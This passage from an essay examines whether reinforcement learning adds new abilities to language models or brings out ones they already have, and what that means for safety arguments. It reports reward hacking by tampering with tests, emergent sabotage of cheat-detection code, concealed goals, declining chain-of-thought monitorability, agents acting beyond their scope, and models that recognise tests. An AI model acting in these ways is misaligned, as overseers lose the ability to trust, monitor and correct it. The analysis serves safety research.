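Another approach is to measure how much RL changes a model. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025), Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues compared published models before and after RL and found that only 5% to 30% of the weights had changed. In R1-Zero, 86% of the weights were the same as in DeepSeek-V3-Base. Supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, changed 85% to 94% of the weights in the models they examined. When they repeated RL and let only the weights that had changed the first time change again, the resulting model was almost identical to the one from the original run.

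RL could add new skills even if it changes only a small share of a model's parameters. The 14% it changed in a model with 671 billion parameters amounts to 94 billion, which is ample room for new skills, and the changes were spread over nearly all parts of the network.

Much of the effect comes from rounding. These models store weights in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) calculates that an update must be at least about 1/256 of a weight's size to change the stored value. For a weight of 0.02, the threshold is about 0.00008, while a typical RL update is about 0.000003. The stored weight changes only if about 26 such updates accumulate in the same direction. Nearly all the weights receive gradients, and the paper cites an experiment in which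 the sparsity disappeared with 32-bit numbers.

Rounding may not be the whole explanation. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) argues that RL does favour certain weights and that low precision only makes this easier to see. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) adds that the share of changed weights grows as RL continues, so a short run is a poor guide to a long one. Either way, the count of changed weights is weak evidence of whether an ability is new.

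In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, with either RL or supervised fine-tuning, and then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. At the same accuracy on the new task, the RL versions kept almost all of their earlier abilities, even without a KL penalty, while the fine-tuned versions lost much of theirs.

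The explanation is that a task usually has many acceptable answers. Shenfeld and colleagues illustrate this with a network that labels pictures of digits as even or odd, where any even digit is an acceptable label for an even picture. RL rewards whichever acceptable label the network already tends to give. Fine-tuning makes it copy the dataset's labels, which it may rarely have chosen itself. Models forgot more when their answers on the new task moved further from the base model's, as measured by the KL divergence. This relationship explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in the digit experiment and 71% in the language models.

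The network forgets less with RL because of the answers it is trained on, not because of RL itself. When the researchers fine-tuned it on the acceptable labels closest to its original outputs, it forgot even less than with RL. They use the name "RL's razor" for the general principle that, among the ways to solve a new task, RL tends toward those closest to the original model.

This supports the elicitation view for short training runs, and it agrees with the earlier result that the best model under a KL penalty is a reweighted version of the pretrained one. However, a model can stay close to the base model on each task and still solve new problems. A small increase in the accuracy of each step barely changes how a solution reads, but over 20 steps it can determine whether the solution is right.

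### Rewards that carry no information

The most direct evidence that RL brings out existing abilities comes from experiments in which the reward carried no information about which answers were right. According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), RL with random rewards raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Nearly three quarters of the gain from correct rewards in this experiment could therefore have come from abilities the model already had.

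The same rewards did little for Llama and OLMo2 models, and made some of them worse. Even for Qwen, most of the gain disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer test. Researchers have several competing explanations:

- The clipping in GRPO may favour tokens that the model already finds probable. For Qwen, that would strengthen a habit of reasoning in the form of computer code, which happens to work well. Other researchers calculate that this effect is too small.
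- Qwen may have memorized the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could complete 54.6% of them word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards switch the model into recalling stored answers.
- The starting score may have been too low. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that Qwen's base model did much worse when the question came in the official chat format, so part of the gain may be recovery from an unsuitable prompt.

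Memorization cannot explain all the gains from random rewards. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used newly generated arithmetic problems to test RL on OLMo, a family of models whose developers publish intermediate versions. RL did little for versions from early in pretraining, even with correct rewards. For later pretraining versions, correct rewards worked but random ones remained weak. Once mid-training had begun, some runs with random rewards also produced large gains.

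To see what the model itself contributed, they trained two versions, one from the end of pretraining and one from early mid-training, on the same saved answers with the same random rewards. When the mid-training version had written the answers, it gained an average of 13.7 points over 16 runs, while the pretraining version gained 2.9. The researchers also tried replacing each question with random tokens. Accuracy rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% when they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem step by step, but hardly changed when they removed it.

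These numbers are large for training without useful feedback, but the highest come from the best of many runs. Random rewards push the weights in random directions, and most runs produce modest gains or losses. A researcher needs the correct answers to pick the best run, and using them brings back the information that the rewards left out. The averages across runs are more reliable evidence, and they still show that some models need only a small change to answer much better.

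Mao and colleagues also found that a model's score before RL is a poor guide to the abilities it already has. Two OLMo versions each solved 3.5% of the problems. After the same RL with correct rewards, the best run reached 8.5% for one version and 55% for the other. A large gain from RL may therefore reveal something about the base model that its test score didn't show.

Together, these results make it risky to generalize from Qwen2.5 models and older mathematics benchmarks, which much of this debate relies on. An RL experiment in that setting needs a comparison run with random rewards to show how much of the gain came from rewarding correct answers.

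### Small experiments and frontier training

All of these experiments are small compared with commercial RL. Yue and colleagues' 450-step run produced about 460,000 rollouts of up to 8,192 tokens each, or at most 3.8 billion tokens. Training R1-Zero, an early model, took more than ten times as many rollouts. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 generates roughly 3.8 billion tokens in a single RL step.

Scale could change the answer in either direction. Pass@256 fell as Yue and colleagues trained for longer, so more of the same training might further narrow the range of problems a model can solve. But a large developer can keep supplying problems at the edge of the model's ability, where the controlled study found real gains, rather than giving it the same 2,000 problems 29 times. Each improvement brings harder problems within reach, and this can happen many times over thousands of training steps. Commercial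 models also increasingly work in environments where they can run code and read the results, whereas most of the models in these experiments produced one uninterrupted answer. Yue and colleagues suggest that richer interaction might let RL go beyond the base model, and they leave open whether more training would.

### One success in a million

Suppose a base model solves a problem once in a million attempts and RL makes it succeed every time. On a strict reading, RL has added no ability, because the base model could already solve the problem, but it has made the problem far cheaper to solve. If each attempt takes 10,000 tokens and a million tokens cost $1, the trained model's answer costs one cent. The base model needs a million attempts on average, which cost about $10,000, and all but one of them are wrong.

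If a base model gives one correct answer in a million attempts, the user must still find it. A proof checker or a good set of tests can identify it, but there is usually no such program for a business plan or a medical diagnosis. The correct answer is then useless, because nobody can recognise it among the 999,999 failures. It is therefore reasonable to call the trained model's skill a new ability in practice, even if pretraining supplied all its components.

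The strict reading also sets no limit on the number of attempts. With unlimited attempts, a language model that samples from its full vocabulary would eventually write any proof. Yue and colleagues make a similar point about picking tokens at random. Saying that the base model could already do something is therefore meaningful only for a given number of attempts, and anyone who makes a claim about elicitation should state that number.

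### A test that would decide it

A decisive experiment would start from a base model whose pretraining text is public and contains no solutions from earlier RL-trained models. It would use new problems with answers that a program can verify completely, such as formal proofs, and keep a large part of them out of training. The researchers would decide in advance how many attempts the base model gets, for example a million per problem. For a model with 7 billion parameters, 200 problems and 5,000 tokens per attempt, this would take about 1.4 × 10²² FLOP, less than half a percent of what DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. The researchers would also have to use the prompt and sampling settings that work best for the base model, so that it did not fail for trivial reasons.

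One copy of the model would then go through thousands of RL steps on problems that became harder as it improved. A second copy would receive random rewards, and a third would get the same amount of more next-token training. All three would attempt the held-out problems that the base model had never solved.

If the base model failed a problem a million times, its success rate on that problem would be below about three in a million, with 95% confidence. If the copy trained with correct rewards solved some of these problems half the time, while the other two copies did not, RL would have raised the success rate on them more than 100,000-fold. If it solved almost none of them, and all its gains were on problems that the base model had also solved, the result would support Pachocki's account, since the experiment could have contradicted it.

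The researchers should also break the newly solved problems into steps and test the base model on each step separately. If the base model can already do every step, RL combined existing skills to solve problems that the base model could not solve in practice. If it fails a million times on a step that the trained model performs routinely, RL added a skill that pretraining had not supplied.

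## What the change means for safety arguments about predictive models

If RL can give a model skills that pretraining did not, it may also give the model new aims. Several influential arguments about the safety of language models assume otherwise. They predate reasoning models and start from the fact that training rewarded a model only for predicting text.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

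In September 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus published *Simulators*, an essay that compares a pretrained model to the laws of physics. Those laws determine how a person moves but have no goals. Janus argued that the model similarly predicts how a text will continue, and that any goals belong to the characters in the text. The same model can continue a saint's diary or a swindler's letters without favouring either.

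The argument relies on two properties of the next-token loss. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each continuation occurs, so a model biased towards one outcome would predict worse. The training text is also fixed in advance, so the model's predictions don't affect which tokens come next, and the model gains nothing during training by steering a text towards an ending that is easier to predict.

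*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), by Evan Hubinger and others, builds a safety strategy on this picture. A user describes a situation in which careful human researchers produce something useful, and the model predicts what they would write. A known danger is that if the user asks for work far beyond human ability, the most plausible author is an AI, possibly a hostile one, and the model may predict what that AI would write. Both works attribute a predictor's dangers to what it predicts, and neither claims that a predictor is harmless.

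RL removes the second property. In a rollout, every token the model writes becomes part of the text it continues, and the reward depends on how that text turns out, so training favors tokens that steer the text toward a higher reward.

Suppose a pretrained model cheats on a programming task in 10% of its rollouts by tampering with the tests. Cheating always passes, while honest attempts pass 30% of the time. The average reward is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3, or 0.37, so cheating has an advantage of +0.63 and honest attempts have an average advantage of −0.07. Training therefore pushes the model towards cheating, no matter how rarely people would have done it.

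A strong KL penalty can limit this. With a penalty coefficient β of 0.2, the reweighted predictor that Korbak and colleagues derived would pass about 99% of the time and cheat in 27% of rollouts. Cheats make up the same share of the pretrained model's passing rollouts (0.1/0.37). RL would then act much like conditioning the pretrained model's predictions on the tests passing.

But that result assumes the model can learn to write only the honest solutions that work. If it can't get better at honest work and can only change how often it cheats, the best cheating rate $c$ satisfies

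$$\frac{c}{1-c} = \frac{0.1}{0.9}\, e^{(1-0.3)/\beta}$$

At β = 0.2, the exponential is about 33 and the model cheats 79% of the time. At β = 0.001, the value DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, it would practically always cheat. The argument fails at the step that treats RL as conditioning, and it fails first on tasks that a model finds easier to fake than to do.

### Why written reasoning was supposed to be readable

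Another argument is that a person or a second model can read a model's chain of thought and notice a plan to cheat, because the model learned to reason in writing from text that people wrote for other people. This also requires that the model need the writing to solve hard problems, and that training give it no reason to disguise what it writes.

*An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) explains that OpenAI built its main monitoring method on that last condition. The company rewards the results of reasoning but leaves the reasoning unsupervised, so the model has no direct incentive to hide a bad intention there. OpenAI hid o1-preview's chain of thought from users mainly to avoid pressure to make it presentable. The method cannot reveal misbehaviour that needs no written reasoning, but it covers the abilities that written reasoning adds.

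Even without supervision, RL can make reasoning harder to read, because a reward for correct answers does not depend on the language the model reasons in. R1-Zero, for example, mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning.

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its newest flagship model, had become harder to monitor. Pachocki gives three causes for the general decline in monitorability. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AI systems, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages. Models have also become better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. Finally, better pretraining has made them much smarter even when they write no reasoning.

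That last cause is independent of RL. A predictor that can reach an answer without writing out its reasoning gives a monitor less to read, so the readability argument would weaken as pretraining improved, even if developers stopped scaling up RL.

### Learning to cheat and what came with it

In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested what else a model learns when RL rewards cheating. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues took a pretrained model and taught it ways to cheat on programming tasks, either in its prompt or through further training on invented documents. They then applied RL in programming environments from Anthropic's own training that they knew to be exploitable. One trick was to exit the test program before any test could fail, using the exit code that signals success.

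At about the same point in training that the model learned to cheat, it also began to do worse on tests of broader misbehaviour, for which it had received no reward. In about half of its answers to questions about its goals, it reasoned about hiding its real aims. When asked to work on code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Safety training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

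The researchers supplied the tricks and selected the environments, so we can't use these percentages to estimate how often commercial training produces such a model. But the results show that rewarding one narrow behaviour can change many others, an effect we would have no reason to expect from a pure predictor's training.

In a further experiment, the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its broader misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. The environments and the reward had not changed, so if the reward alone determined what the model became, a few words in the prompt should have made little difference. The broader misbehaviour depended on what the cheating implied about whoever did it, and a model learns such associations mainly from human text.

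### A character selected from the pretraining text

Anthropic's *The persona selection model* (2026) proposes that a model learns to portray many characters during pretraining, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant that users talk to. On this account, each response that training reinforces is evidence about the assistant's character. A response that cheats unasked suggests a character who is probably untrustworthy in other ways, but if the prompt asked for cheating, the same response suggests a character who follows instructions. Anthropic compares this to the difference between being a bully and playing one in a school play.

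Under Bayes' rule, such evidence could add up quickly. Suppose the assistant has a 2% chance of being a malicious character, and a malicious character is ten times as likely as an honest one to cheat without being told to. One instance of unrequested cheating raises the chance to 17%, and a second, independent one raises it to 67%. If both kinds of character are equally likely to cheat when told to, cheating on request leaves the chance at 2%. RL does not literally perform this calculation, but the example shows why an instruction to cheat could matter more than the cheating itself.

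If the account is right, much of *Simulators* applies even after RL. The finished model still portrays characters, although post-training has made one of them far more likely than the rest. Developers could then improve a model's behaviour by adding stories about admirable AI systems to its pretraining text. Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that RL tends towards solutions close to the original model also fits this account, at least for short training runs.

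Anthropic's researchers are confident that persona selection explains an important part of how current assistants behave. They are less sure that it explains everything, since post-training might also give a model goals separate from those of the character it portrays. They also do not know whether the account will hold as developers scale up post-training, which had already grown substantially in 2025, so they leave open whether it applies to models trained with heavy RL.

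### Judged behaviour and borrowed character

Pachocki thinks neither rewards nor selected characters are reliable enough. He distinguishes goal alignment, where a model tries to do what someone asks, from value alignment, where it acts on sound principles even when its instructions conflict or the situation is unfamiliar. He thinks value alignment matters more in the long run, and it requires principles to carry over to situations that training never covered.

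One way to train for good behaviour is to include it in the reward. A judge, usually another AI, checks the model's actions against a written set of principles, and RL reinforces the actions that comply. This works well on average, but depends on what the judge saw during training and how the model generalizes from that. Pachocki gives the example of the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents kept to a rule against manipulating people, but took other actions that were out of scope and violated the spirit of what they had learned elsewhere.

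The other way is to use what the model learned in pretraining, either by writing training text that encourages good behaviour or by steering the model towards a well-behaved character. He gives the persona selection model as an example. He thinks this breaks down if developers then train the model hard enough to achieve very difficult goals, because it can learn motivated reasoning that still sounds principled but favours whatever achieves the goal. He believes this probably happened in recent cybersecurity incidents involving another company's model.

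This second failure would be especially hard for a monitor to detect, because the model would still reason in plain English and appeal to the right principles. It would have learned to find a justification, so it would not need to hide anything.

This is in some tension with Pachocki's view that RL mainly brings out abilities the pretrained model already has. The two are compatible if RL adds little to what a model can do but strongly affects how it uses its abilities. In that case, how well a model predicts text indicates how dangerous it could be, while its later training largely determines how it behaves. Pachocki describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, but he doubts that progress on alignment will sufficiently outpace progress in general intelligence.

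### What a limit on pretraining loss would catch

In his November essay for OpenAI, Pachocki proposes that developers agree not to cross common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. His example of a sufficient advance is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), which cites Reuters, the essay does not specify exactly what the milestone is, how to measure it or who would verify it.

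A limit on loss would apply to any improvement in the predictor, whether it came from a larger training run, better text or a new method discovered by an AI system. A limit on computing power would not cover improvements from new methods. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus and is quoted by thezvi prefers a limit based on perplexity, which is calculated from loss, because more efficient use of compute seems to account for much of the recent acceleration in AI research.

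The limit would also help preserve monitoring. If better prediction is what lets models manage without written reasoning, holding the loss steady would stop one of the three trends that make them harder to monitor. This is a stronger reason for the proposal than the general correlation between loss and ability, because it connects the loss to the safety tool that developers would be trying to protect or replace.

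Such a limit might apply soon. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's published scores. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026. At the faster rate, the loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months and to 0.68 in about six months. Pachocki expects new transformative abilities between those last two values. At the slower rate, reaching that range would take roughly three years. The faster line covers less than a year of models, so the trend could easily change, but developers who want a limit in this range may have little time to agree on one.

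### Gains that the limit would miss

OpenAI's scores plateaued after GPT-4, so a limit set slightly below GPT-4's score in 2023 would have allowed nearly all the progress that came from the first reasoning models.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates the size of this gap for models whose weights anyone can download. He took 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters, and measured how well their base models predicted text published after their training data ended. He then fitted each finished model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, to its base model's loss and its release date:

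$$\text{score} = a + b \times \text{loss} + c \times \text{date}$$

The coefficient $c$, the yearly gain among models with equally good predictors, was 6.9 points (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of that pace remained when the loss stayed fixed. Two years under a limit would then bring about as much progress as one year without it. The result was similar whether he measured loss on code, web pages or other text, which suggests OpenAI's use of code alone may matter less than critics feared.

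Ivanov warns that the estimate may not apply to the largest closed developers, particularly under a limit that leaves post-training as the main way to improve. The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Developers would probably put more people and chips into RL, which would speed up the remaining progress. But open models often learn from the outputs of stronger ones, and they would benefit less from this if the stronger models were subject to the same limit. In the chess experiments, RL also brought smaller gains when the pretrained model was worse, so progress with a fixed predictor might slow over time.

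Resources have already shifted this way at OpenAI. In August 2026 it restricted work on Astra to more secure systems, and the following week the chips allocated to models of that class fell 59.2%. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, increases for other models offset about 85% of the decline. A limit on pretraining could similarly move compute into RL instead of leaving it unused.

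A limit on improving the predictor would restrain the source of new abilities, but it would also give developers more reason to train existing models harder on difficult goals. That would be worrying if Pachocki is right about motivated reasoning, because he thinks the pressure of such training can corrupt a well-behaved character.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, consider it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. Such a system could probably build more capable successors despite the proposed limit. They still support the proposal because slower progress gives more time and developers could add restrictions on post-training later.

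### Ways around the limit

A developer could also make a capable model look like a poor predictor. Larsen and colleagues point out that a model that never writes the letter Z could be extremely capable and still have infinite perplexity, because it gives zero probability to text that contains the letter. A less obvious version would be enough to pass a test. If a model gave one token in a thousand a probability of $e^{-100}$, its average loss would rise by about 0.1, enough to raise a score of 0.68 to 0.78. Auditors could look for such tricks in the training code and data, or train the model briefly to see whether the missing ability returns.

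Legitimate changes to training would be harder to judge. Larsen and colleagues ask what should happen if a developer switches to predicting several tokens at once or to filling in masked words. Because "the objective" has different meanings, the rule has to specify which kind of training it covers. Mid-training raises a similar difficulty, because a developer could measure the base model early, then continue with next-token training on solutions from an earlier reasoning model and call this post-training.

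Loss per token also can't be compared directly between companies that use different tokenizers. Davidmanheim (2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*) says that Anthropic's tokenizer splits words into many more pieces than OpenAI's, which lowers its loss per token. A limit that didn't correct for this would therefore stop Anthropic sooner than OpenAI. OpenAI employees replied that the company had not made a specific proposal and that adjusting for the difference was not hard.

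Even if everyone obeyed a limit, developers could keep discovering better pretraining methods. Larsen and colleagues call the unused discoveries an overhang. If the limit ended, or one company broke it, developers could quickly make up much of the lost progress, and anyone who stole the methods could use them at once. Larsen and colleagues would therefore restrict research on pretraining methods as well as the training runs. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, would rather cap compute or delay the deployment of new models.

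The "other measurements" in Pachocki's proposal could cover gains from RL if they included tests of the finished model. But Pachocki also expects models to become more aware of when they are being tested, and a model that recognises a test can behave differently during it. A base model's loss on held-out text is less exposed to this problem, but it doesn't measure what RL does afterwards. If developers relied on loss alone, they would have to keep raising the minimum permitted loss as post-training improved to hold the ability of finished models constant, so each year's models would start from a weaker predictor.
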